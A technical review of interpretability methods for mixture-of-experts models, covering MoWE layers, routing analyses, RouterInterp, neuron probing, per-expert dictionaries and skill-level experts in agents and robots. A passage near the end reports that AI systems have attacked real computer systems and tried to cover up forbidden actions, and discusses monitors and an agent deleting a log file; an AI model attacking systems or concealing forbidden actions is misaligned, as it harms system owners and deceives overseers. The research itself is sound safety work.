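An example with three experts, A, B and C, shows the difference between the standard layer and the MoWE layer. The token vector is (1, 2, 0), and the router selects A with a weight of 0.6 and C with a weight of 0.4. In the standard layer, A outputs the vector (5, 0, 5) and C outputs (−5, 5, 5). In the MoWE layer, A outputs the number 5 and C outputs the number 10.

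| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: weighted output of A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard: weighted output of C | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Standard: update** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| MoWE: weighted output of A | 3 | – | – |
| MoWE: weighted output of C | – | – | 4 |
| **MoWE: update** | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In the standard update, the 1 in the first coordinate remains after A and C partly cancel, but a reader can't tell this from the update. In the MoWE update, the 3 can only have come from A, and the 0 means that B contributed nothing.

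This guarantee holds only within one layer's update. The model then adds the update to the residual stream, which gives (1, 2, 0) + (3, 0, 4) = (4, 2, 4). The first coordinate now combines A's 3 with a 1 that was already there. That 1 may have come from an earlier layer's expert for that coordinate or from attention, which can write to any coordinate. Experts in the next layer read all three coordinates and can blend them into one number. To trace a value in the stream to its source, one therefore has to record every layer's update separately. A single coordinate can also mix several concepts, because an expert's eight hidden values could respond to eight different things and still add up to one output.

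#### A task with 32 known causes

To test whether separate coordinates help, Mankash and colleagues first built a task with known answers. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes, which makes certain bits likely to be on in a 256-bit observation and a 128-bit target. The model must predict the target from the observation, so it needs to infer the cause. The team compared dense, standard MoE and MoWE networks. The MoE and MoWE networks had 32 experts with four active, and each MoWE expert had four coordinates to itself.

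Both routers learned to choose experts by cause. Their choices carried about 3.0 nats of information about the cause (a nat is about 1.44 bits), out of a possible 3.47. A coordinate's purity is the largest cause's share of that coordinate's total association with all causes, so a coordinate associated equally with four causes and no others would have a purity of 0.25. MoWE's output coordinates were purer than those of both other networks, and so were its four-coordinate slices. Setting one slice to zero also hurt predictions for a narrower set of causes in MoWE than in the standard MoE. Because the two routers' choices were equally informative about the cause, the difference probably comes from where the experts write their outputs.

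All three networks predicted 97.8% of bits and about 6% of complete targets correctly, which is the limit set by the noise. The eight bits linked to a cause come on with probability 0.95, and the other 120 stay off with probability 0.98, so even a perfect model would get a complete target right only 0.95⁸ × 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 5.9% of the time. Because all three networks reached this limit, their matching scores do not show that separate coordinates can be used without losing accuracy.

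#### Readability in language models

Mankash and colleagues then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of science and code. A language model acting as judge read 20 passages in which a coordinate was strongly active and wrote a description. It then scored how well the description fitted 20 new passages, which gives r, and how well a description borrowed from another coordinate fitted them, which gives q. The specificity score is

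(r − q) / (1 − q)

so a description that fits every coordinate equally well earns nothing. The team also scored the coordinates after a random rotation, which keeps all the information but turns each coordinate into a blend of the original ones. In the table, loss is the average error in predicting the next token, in nats, and lower is better.

| | Dense | Standard MoE | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 103.5 million | 363.7 million | 274.2 million |
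| Loss | 2.452 | 2.22 | 2.417 |
| Own description (r) | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.601 |
| Borrowed description (q) | 0.317 | 0.495 | 0.162 |
| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

The standard MoE had the best raw score only because its descriptions were broad. More than half of its strongest passages were code, and a description such as "program code" fits many coordinates. Individual coordinates had a meaning of their own only in MoWE. In the dense and standard MoE models, they were no more readable than random blends of coordinates.

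This result does not conflict with what Herbst and colleagues found, because they probed neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues scored the sum of the experts' outputs. Together, the results suggest that a standard MoE layer separates concepts and then mixes them again at its output.

An SAE trained on the dense model's updates narrowed the gap. Its features scored 0.489, too close to MoWE's 0.523 for the experiment to establish a difference. An SAE trained on MoWE's own updates scored 0.556. MoWE's coordinates are thus roughly as readable as SAE features, and they have no reconstruction error because the model uses them directly. The scores come from only one trained model of each kind, and they don't show why MoWE did better than the dense model. MoWE's rule sets about 95% of the coordinates to zero for any token, so sparsity alone could explain some or all of the gain.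 Testing a layer with equally sparse but shared outputs would show how much.

#### From right angles to rectangles

Given the words "A right angle is 90", the MoWE model predicts "degrees" with a probability of 0.715. It has 722 active coordinates across its 19 layers when it makes this prediction. Mankash and colleagues had already labelled the model's coordinates, and they set each active one to zero in turn to see what changed later in the network. They picked out a path of four coordinates, in layers 3, 7, 8 and 13, whose labels relate to numbers and measurement. Zeroing any of the first three weakened the next one on the path.

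Removing all four lowered the model's score for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95% of random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15. But the probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670. It would have fallen to about 0.30 if the scores of all other words had not changed. The scores of competing words must therefore have fallen almost as much, so most of the effect was not specific to "degrees".

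Next, the team took the seven largest positive values from the right-angle prompt and added them to the same coordinates for "A rectangle has four". At 1.5 times their original strength, "degrees" rose from 166th place to first, and the probability of "sides" fell from 0.226 to 0.007. None of 500 random sets of coordinates did the same. But the probability of "degrees" reached only 0.098, so the change suppressed the right answer more than it promoted the new one. Mankash and colleagues chose this family of prompts from 76 candidates and used the lowest strength that worked, so the case illustrates such a transfer but does not show how often they succeed.

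They also built a simple safeguard. A detector using 15 coordinates flagged 99 of 100 requests about building explosives and 8 of 100 harmless ones. When it fired, the system added seven stored values from one example of a refusal. In all 99 cases, the next word after "I am" became "not". Adding the equivalent seven values in the dense model produced no new refusals, but a dense update spreads over all 768 coordinates, so seven of them hold a smaller part of it. The test sentences used new wording but named the same objects as the training sentences, such as bombs and birdhouses. The team did not examine what the model would have written after "not".

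### What readability costs

How much performance MoWE gives up depends on the baseline. Its loss is 0.035 lower than that of a dense model with the same computation per token. But MoWE has 2.6 times as many parameters as the dense model, and a developer with room for those could train a standard MoE instead. MoWE's loss is about 0.20 higher than the standard MoE's, which corresponds to a perplexity of 11.2 instead of 9.2. The standard MoE had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation, so separate coordinates may not account for the whole gap.

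It is also unclear how the performance gap changes with size. Monet's five-example gap was widest in its largest model. In a shorter trial with a wider vector of 1,024 coordinates, MoWE's loss was 0.32 above the dense model's after 3 billion tokens, although it was falling faster. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested most intrinsically interpretable designs only at small or moderate scale, and that very large numbers of experts make training more vulnerable to uneven routing.

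The measures of readability in the table below differ too much to rank the designs by them.

| Design | What becomes readable | How researchers measured it | Largest model tested | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Which small experts run, and which subjects need them | Example tokens; deleting experts by subject or programming language | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.9 to 1.7 benchmark points below a dense model with 3.8 billion |
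| MoE-X | Single neurons inside experts | Chess and language tests, compared with SAEs | A language model compared with GPT-2 | Performance comparable to dense models |
| Mixture of decoders | The gate value of each decoder | Probes on single decoders; steering rated by language models | 3 billion parameters | Some approximation error; about eight times the parameters of the original layer |
| Geometric routing | The words each expert promotes | Inspection of word lists; steering, blocking and overwriting experts | 84 million parameters | Perplexity 1.2 to 1.9 above a linear router |
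| Mixture of Wide Experts | Each coordinate of a layer's update | Descriptions scored by a language model; removing and transferring values | 274 million parameters | Loss 0.20 above a standard MoE with a third more parameters |

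## Finding out what the experts in an existing model do

Few developers design their MoE models to be readable, so investigators usually have to study a finished model as it is. The work has four stages: recording the routing, explaining why the router selects each expert, labelling what the experts do, and decomposing what they write to the residual stream. Researchers have published methods for all four, but they disagree about whether experts specialise in subjects, narrow tasks or mixtures of unrelated things. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different parts of the model.

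### What a routing log leaves out

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight per layer for each token. There are about 1.43 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, far too many to list and interpret one by one. A reply of 500 tokens adds 500 × 48 × 8 = 192,000 entries to the log.

An entry in a routing log might read "layer 20, expert 71, weight 0.18". From this, a reader can't tell which property of the token raised the expert's score or what the expert then output. As in Jordan and Jacobs's tree, the weight is also an unreliable measure of how much the expert contributed, because experts' outputs differ in size.

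A useful recording includes the length of each expert's weighted output and the surrounding text. It should also include the scores of the experts that did not run, since explaining a selection means explaining why one expert scored higher than another.

### The same experts for every subject

Averaging a log over many texts can show whether different subjects use different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tried this on three open models: OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has two shared experts. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. For each layer, they then took three steps:

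1. Record the router's probabilities for all experts at the last token of each question, and average them by domain.
2. Rank the experts within each domain. Keep those that are in the top k in more than 80% of the domains (at least eight of the nine), where k is the number the model runs per token.
3. Compare the remaining experts by their average rank and by how much that rank varies. Drop any expert that another one beats on both.

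Wang and colleagues call the survivors a standing committee, which had between one and five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts held 70.5% of the routing weight. The top experts for different domains also overlapped heavily. When two domains' sets of top experts were compared, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one averaged about 0.87 in all three models. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share about one expert, for a ratio of about 0.07. The researchers conclude that a small core handles reasoning and syntax for every subject, while the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

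The concentration mostly follows from the overlap, which is striking. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs six routed experts per token, and if they had equal weights, any four would hold 67% of the weight. The same arithmetic accounts for most of the study's Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the same k of E experts always ran, with equal weights, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E.

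| Model | Active and available routed experts | Reported Gini | Gini if the same experts always ran equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

How much the overlap means depends on where in the text the researchers looked. If every exam prompt ends with the same words, such as "Answer:", the last token is the same for a chemistry question as for a law question, and one would expect similar routing. A test on other text partly supports this worry. Wang and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. Small committees appeared again in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but in the 14 layers they list, only eight of the 28 places in the web-text committees went to an expert from the same layer's exam committee. The committees also changed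 with the number of active experts. When OLMoE ran six experts per token instead of eight, 39% of the original members remained.

Next, the team blocked one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Depending on the layer, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. The committee members clearly matter, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare this with blocking other experts, chosen at random or matched for how often they run. The scores also suggest that the model lost the ability to answer in the required form. With layer 26's committee blocked, 3% of the answers were right and 59% were wrong. Random picks from four options would be right a quarter of the time, so many of the wrong answers were probably not valid choices.

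The evidence for a division between reasoning and knowledge is weaker. The researchers matched a word to a committee expert if it repeatedly activated that expert in at least three domains. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" can meet this criterion, but the name of an enzyme seldom appears in three domains, so they could hardly have matched it to an expert this way.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) avoided the last-token problem by counting every token. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, through gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they divided each part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code makes up 8% of all tokens and 24% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. A few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1. Broad subjects therefore explain little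 of the routing in this model, unlike in EMO, whose training produced groups of experts for subjects such as medicine and politics.

### Explaining why the router selects an expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that a typical expert specialises in a collection of unrelated details. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with the superposition of features. If they are right, a label such as "medical expert" will usually fail to describe what an expert does, and an explanation has to list the details.

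SAE features are a natural way to find them. A router's score is usually a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, and an SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of features. Each active feature therefore raises or lowers the score by a definite amount. The method has three steps.

**1. Select features.** For each expert i, the method calculates a margin

mᵢ = hᵢ − τᵢ

where hᵢ is the expert's score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The expert runs if the margin is positive. Suppose the model runs four experts, expert 2 has a score of 2.0, and the fourth-highest score among the others is 1.6. The margin is 0.4. If a feature for electronic components contributes 0.7 to it, removing that feature would lower the margin to −0.3, and expert 2 would not run.

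The method estimates these contributions from the slope of the margin, so it doesn't have to rerun the model without each feature. It averages a feature's positive contributions over the tokens that went to the expert and subtracts the average over the other tokens. For example, a feature that adds an average of 0.5 on the expert's tokens and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.4. The method assigns each feature to only one expert and keeps the 45 highest-scoring features for each expert.

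**2. Collect contrasting examples.** For each feature, the researchers gather passages where the feature is active, some in which the expert runs and some in which it does not. They need both because the feature alone rarely determines whether the expert runs. For example, an expert might receive an opening bracket after a function name but not one in ordinary prose.

**3. Writing and scoring an explanation.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the examples and writes an explanation of when the expert runs. To score the explanation, a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, uses it to judge whether the expert runs on new passages.

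#### Can the features predict the routing?

Before asking whether a description is any good, it makes sense to check that the features contain the necessary information. Lasy and colleagues trained a small classifier for each expert to predict from the SAE features whether the expert would run. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of predicted selections that happened) and recall R (the share of actual selections that the classifier predicted):

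F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For comparison, they predicted the routing from the current and previous tokens, and from the 128 largest entries in the token's vector, an input as sparse as the SAE features.

| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and previous tokens | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Largest entries of the vector | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
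| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.73 comes from layer 12. In layer 4, two tokens of text predict the routing almost as well as the features do, and in layer 16 the raw entries predict it better than the features. The SAE also reconstructs the model's activations worst in layer 16, leaving 19% of the variance unexplained. Anyone using this method should check the SAE's quality in each layer, because a bad explanation may result from a poor SAE. Even a perfect SAE would probably not predict every selection, because these SAEs use the vector from before the layer's attention step, which can add information from other tokens before the router scores the experts.

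#### Can words describe it?

For the written explanations, the scoring model received 100 passages per expert. The expert ran on at least one token in only 15 of them. A scorer that always answered "selected" would get an F1 of 0.26, so scores should be compared with that baseline.

| What the explanation is based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens the expert receives most often | 0.30 | 0.34 |
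| Passages where the expert's output was largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token lists, which represent earlier methods of studying routing, score barely above the floor. RouterInterp's gain seems to come from grouping the examples by feature, because a language model that read whole passages without the grouping scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b.

A score of 0.49 is still modest. In one version of the test, average precision was 0.47 and average recall was 0.64. At those rates, a test on 100 passages with 15 real cases would find about ten of them and raise about eleven false alarms. The scoring model is probably not the main problem, because on 150 of the judgments it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while pairs of human raters agreed 81% of the time.

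In the paper's sample explanation, expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b runs on words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", on the ends of brand names such as Leica, and on "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier". These entries are specific and easy to check. The explanation also lists "technical and structured writing", covering code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms. This entry is weaker because it would fit a large part of any technical text, and entries like it may cause some of the false alarms.

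### How mixed are the experts?

To measure how unrelated an expert's features are, Lasy and colleagues took its 20 most predictive features, had a language model describe each one, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. If an expert covered a single subject, its features would all fall into one cluster.

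If every feature landed in a random cluster, the expected number would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

so the experts are more coherent than random collections but nowhere near a single subject. The exact position between these extremes is uncertain. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and random features would cover fewer clusters if some were larger than others, so the experts may be closer to random than they look. On the other hand, a real subject can extend over several of 50 clusters. Medicine might include one for anatomy, one for drugs and one for diseases. The rule that gives each feature to only one expert could also exaggerate the mixing, because if three experts all handled medicine, the rule would divide the medical features among them.

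Lasy and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons to expect mixed experts. The first is that features that seldom occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Bruises and diodes hardly ever come up at the same point in a text, so one expert can deal with both. Bruises and fractures often do, and would compete for the same neurons. Mixing unrelated subjects therefore reduces interference, but related subjects that share an expert can reuse some of the same computation. The argument doesn't show which effect is larger.

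The other reason is load balancing, which spreads each subject over all the experts when it is applied to only a few texts at a time. Qiu and colleagues found this effect with micro-batches. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so this explanation applies to OLMoE only if its balancing loss counted tokens over smaller portions of the batch.

An experiment could tell the two reasons apart by training the same model once with local balancing and once with global balancing, then counting the clusters its experts cover in each case. The globally balanced experts should cover noticeably fewer clusters if local balancing causes the mixing, and about as many if interference causes it.

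Studies have reported experts that favour one language, and experts whose removal stops a model from refusing requests. These experts could still have mixed roles. As Lasy and colleagues point out, such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but it may also do other things.

### Neurons inside the experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* is more optimistic, reporting that experts perform narrow tasks and that their neurons are unusually clean. The evidence about neurons comes from k-sparse probing of 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, elements of computer code, and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas).

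For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then calculated for every neuron j

aⱼ = | average activation on examples − average activation on other tokens |

A neuron that averages 3.1 inside LaTeX formulas and 0.2 elsewhere has a value of 2.9, the difference between the two. The probe used only the k neurons with the highest values, with k from 1 to 64. It was trained on three quarters of the tokens and tested on the rest.

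Two features of the design make it hard to interpret the result that single neurons detect concepts better in experts than in dense models. The first is that the paper reports each concept's score for the best layer and, in MoE models, for the best expert. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best score is chosen from 1,024 candidates, whereas a dense model with 16 layers has only 16. Suppose every probe deserves a score of 0.70, and chance typically shifts each measured score by 0.03. The best of 16 independent probes would then score about 0.75, and the best of 1,024 about 0.80, even though the neurons in both models detect the concept equally well. Choosing the best probe on a separate set of tokens would remove this advantage, but the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

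The other feature is that each expert's probes used only tokens that the router had already sent to that expert. This is partly reasonable, since the expert's neurons never process any others. But a neuron that responds to both LaTeX and recipes will appear to respond only to LaTeX if the router sends recipes elsewhere, so the score depends on the router as well as the neuron. The filtering can also upset the balance between examples and other tokens. If 95% of the tokens an expert receives are LaTeX, a probe that always predicts "LaTeX" gets an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Unless the researchers restored the balance after filtering, picking the best expert would have favoured those with the highest share of examples in their samples.

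Both effects grow with the number of experts, so they could also produce the paper's finding that models with sparser routing have cleaner neurons. Mixtral has eight experts per layer, while the more sparsely routed Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128. Probing a dense model on the same filtered tokens, with the same number of candidates, would show how much of the difference remains.

Other recent work also finds readable neurons but no clear advantage for experts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activations count separately, and that dense and MoE models are "roughly similar". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Goodfire also found that few neurons matter for any one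 token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in an MoE model raised its loss by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts automatically. For each expert, they found the 20 passages with its largest single contributions to the residual stream, measured as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model was given these passages and the three words the expert promoted most where its contribution peaked in each, and wrote a one-sentence label. A scoring model then tried to use the label to distinguish ten passages that activated the expert from ten that did not. Most experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B scored above 0.8.

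These scores are far higher than RouterInterp's, but they come from an easier test. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering "active" scores 0.67. The positive passages also came from the expert's strongest activations, the same kind the label was based on. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method in their own test, it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. A label can therefore correctly describe the text that activates an expert most strongly but miss most of the other text the expert processes.

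*The Expert Strikes Back* tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect, using 30 OLMoE experts and 20 sentences for each, generated from its label alone. Every sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight of the layer's 64 experts by direct contribution to the target word's score. In 80% of cases, the router did not select the expert on sentences written for other experts.

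The top-eight result is limited evidence of an expert's effect, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and any of them that contributes something positive is automatically in the top eight. The control result is also close to chance, since an average expert is inactive for 56 of every 64 tokens, or 87.5%. The experiment does show that the labels help predict which experts the router will select on sentences designed to fit those labels. The cases in which the expert ranked first are better evidence of its effect, but even there the researchers calculated its direct contribution without switching it off.

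The labels are the main evidence for the claim that experts perform narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical names after parts such as "-amine", and a third handles abbreviations from role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to mentions of Iran's provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues argue that even an expert restricted to one subject usually performs a specific operation within it.

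They support this by counting the words each expert promotes. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is consistent with experts having narrow tasks, but finer clusters almost always increase the measured difference. A general zoology expert would also score higher once "bee" and "whale" had separate clusters.

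### Four things that "expert specialisation" can mean

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert might have one neuron that responds only to injuries and another that responds only to electronic components. Each neuron is easy to interpret, but the expert as a whole has two unrelated functions, so knowing that it ran doesn't reveal which one the token used. A label based on the expert's largest outputs may mention only injuries if the injury neuron writes a longer vector. The layer then adds the outputs of its experts together, so each coordinate of the sum mixes their contributions.

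| What is being read | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron inside an expert | Probes with one neuron, on tokens sent to the expert | Often detects a single concept |
| An expert at its peaks | Labels from its 20 largest contributions | Most score above 0.8 on a balanced test |
| The decision to use an expert | Predictive features; explanations tested on ordinary selections | About 11 clusters of meaning; scores of 0.49 and 0.60 |
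| A coordinate of the layer's summed output | Descriptions tested by Mankash and colleagues | No more readable than a random blend |

The remaining disagreement is over whether a short label can adequately describe a whole expert. Present evidence suggests that it usually can't, at least if the label has to cover the tokens the router routinely sends there. Lasy and colleagues leave open the possibility that the router groups tokens that need similar processing even if their subjects differ, which would narrow the disagreement. For example, an expert that receives both the end of a quotation and the end of a line of code looks mixed by subject, but its function might be to close what an earlier token opened. Clustering features by their descriptions would miss this, so a better test would compare the expert's outputs for each kind of token.

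### A dictionary for each expert

If an expert has several functions, finding out which one it performed on a particular token requires decomposing its output. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the layer's summed output has to infer which parts came from which expert, even though the router already provides that information.

Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, use it directly. They worked on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model that runs eight of 128 routed experts per token. Each expert gets its own dictionary of 512 features, and the system opens only the dictionaries of the experts that ran. For expert i, the reconstruction of its output y is

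ŷ = Dᵢ · TopK₄(ReLU(Eᵢy + bᵢ))

Here Eᵢ and bᵢ score the 512 features against the output, TopK₄ keeps the four strongest, and Dᵢ turns them back into a vector. A token therefore uses at most 8 × 4 = 32 features, chosen from 8 × 512 = 4,096 candidates out of 65,536 in all. (The formula leaves out a constant average that the method subtracts and adds back.)

After training on ten million tokens, these dictionaries explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. A higher figure could result simply from having more features or fewer candidates to search, so Bistras and Johnson trained three alternatives that also used up to 32 features per token. In two of them, the dictionary depended on the expert's rank for that token, from first to eighth choice, rather than on which expert it was.

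| How the system chooses a dictionary | Features stored | Candidates per token | Rebuilding the output | Predicting it from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, with large dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, with small dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, with identities shuffled for every text | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

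The large dictionaries use as much storage as the expert dictionaries, so capacity can't explain the gap between 0.481 and 0.518. The small ones have the same number of candidates as the expert dictionaries. The shuffled version has the same structure, but none of its dictionaries is paired with a fixed expert. Its low score shows that the match between expert and dictionary matters.

The last column reports a harder task, in which the dictionaries predict each expert's output using only the token's vector before it enters the experts. The advantage is larger on this task, partly because a shuffled dictionary has no information about which of the eight experts' outputs to predict.

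Some of the gain may come from geometry rather than meaning. Each expert has 704 hidden neurons, so its outputs can occupy at most 704 of the vector's 2,816 dimensions. Knowing which expert ran therefore rules out at least three quarters of the dimensions before any training. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes. They also have not compared their dictionary with simply keeping the four neurons in each expert that contribute most. If neurons are as clean as Herbst and colleagues and Cammarata believe, keeping those neurons might work nearly as well.

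Bistras and Johnson state that their results don't show that the features mean anything to a human. The reconstructions miss almost half of the variance in the real outputs, and the researchers haven't tested whether the model still predicts text well when the reconstructions replace those outputs. Because each expert has a separate dictionary, a concept that several experts use may appear several times under different numbers, and no one has yet counted the duplicates. The results cover one layer of one model, and the researchers had already used the evaluation texts while developing the method.

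Even so, the approach fits well with RouterInterp. An investigator could use SAE features to explain why expert 2 ran and the expert's own dictionary to see what it output. If the token was "diode" but the dictionary's active entries were about injuries, one of the two explanations must be wrong. Bistras and Johnson suggest using per-expert dictionaries to test whether experts specialise in many separate features.

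### Starting from a question about behaviour

Applying all this to a whole model would be a large job. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, so at 45 features per expert, RouterInterp would have to examine 276,480 features. Decomposing the outputs would be additional work. The explanations would also be incomplete and leave out attention.

Two leading interpretability teams have stopped prioritising complete accounts of this kind. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and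 describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they have made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

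An MoE model is more manageable to study if the investigator starts with a behaviour, such as an agent deleting a log file, and collects runs in which it happens along with similar runs in which it doesn't. Comparing the two sets identifies the experts whose contributions differ, and only those experts need explanations and dictionaries. An expert found this way probably affects other behaviours too, so its explanation has to cover them before anyone decides to switch it off.

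## Following skills through an agent as it acts

A robot takes many steps to put a mug in a microwave, so a list of the experts that ran at one moment explains very little of the task. To follow a skill, an investigator needs to know when it starts and stops, what comes next, and whether the agent uses it in other tasks. An investigator can get this from a log only if the system changes experts about as often as its behaviour changes.

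### Keeping the same experts for longer

Mixture-of-experts language models switch experts much faster than that, at nearly every token, and each layer chooses separately. Even a short command to delete a file can add thousands of expert choices to the log, and no single entry stands for "delete the file". The skill may exist as a pattern across many entries, which someone would still have to find.

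*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* adapts gpt-oss-20b, a 24-layer model, by treating a set of experts as an option, meaning a behaviour that continues until a stopping condition ends it. A small controller in each layer stores a list of allowed experts, called a mask, and the ordinary router chooses four experts per token from that list. At every token, the controller either keeps the mask or replaces it.

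Each replacement carries a deliberation cost, η. Training makes a replacement more likely only when

V − Q > η

where Q is the estimated value of continuing with the present mask and V is the expected value of choosing a new one. If Q is −0.50 and V is −0.47, changing would gain 0.03. With η = 0.02 the controller learns to change the mask in such cases, and with η = 0.04 it learns to keep it. The reward at each token measures how well the adapted model agrees with the original.

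The table gives results with 16 of the 32 experts allowed at a time. MATH is a set of mathematics problems, and MMMLU is a multilingual version of the MMLU exam.

| | Original model | η = 0.02 | η = 0.03 | η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask changes per token in a layer (on MATH) | 58.6% | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MATH | 71.5% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| MMLU | 79.5% | 72.5% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| MMMLU | 67.5% | 59.5% | 56.5% | 49.5% |

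The original model has no masks, so its rate is how often its choices would have forced a change to a set of 16 experts. Each accuracy comes from 200 questions and has a margin of error of six or seven points. Allowing only eight experts was much more damaging, and the best MATH score fell to 27.5%.

The researchers wanted to save memory, since a computer needs to hold only the allowed experts. They did not test whether a mask corresponds to anything a person could name. Each of the 24 layers changes its mask separately. At a change rate of 4.1%, one layer's mask lasts about 24 tokens, or roughly a sentence, which seems a promising length for a skill. If the changes are independent, however, at least one layer changes its mask at about 63% of tokens, so the masks still don't show when the model as a whole switches from one skill to another. The researchers note that one controller could in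 principle set the masks for all the layers together, but they used separate controllers to keep the problem tractable.

### One choice for a whole robot

In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) modified two existing vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They mainly studied one of them, π₀. Each forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) produces an action chunk, a short series of movements. The router receives a summary of the images, the instruction and the robot's position, and selects one expert to use at every layer. A log of the router's choices therefore needs only one entry per chunk.

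The experts are small corrections to one pretrained network. Each replaces a weight matrix W of the feed-forward layers with

W + (α/r) BA

where α is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is 16. If W has 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 4 million numbers, while A and B together hold 80,000. B starts at zero, so every expert begins as an exact copy of the pretrained network. All experts also share the attention layers. When a researcher says that an expert "grasps", much of the grasping may therefore happen in the shared part, with the expert only tipping the network towards it.

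The model learned to imitate demonstrations without skill labels, with a load-balancing term to prevent collapse. Shah and colleagues then counted how often the router selected each of 16 experts on LIBERO-10, a benchmark of ten long simulated household tasks numbered T0 to T9.

| Expert | What it seems to do | Share of the router's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | Carries a grasped object to its destination | 35–45% on each of five tasks |
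| B | Lets go and lifts the gripper away | 35–45% on each of almost the same five |
| C | Approaches and grasps thin handles | 67% on T5 |
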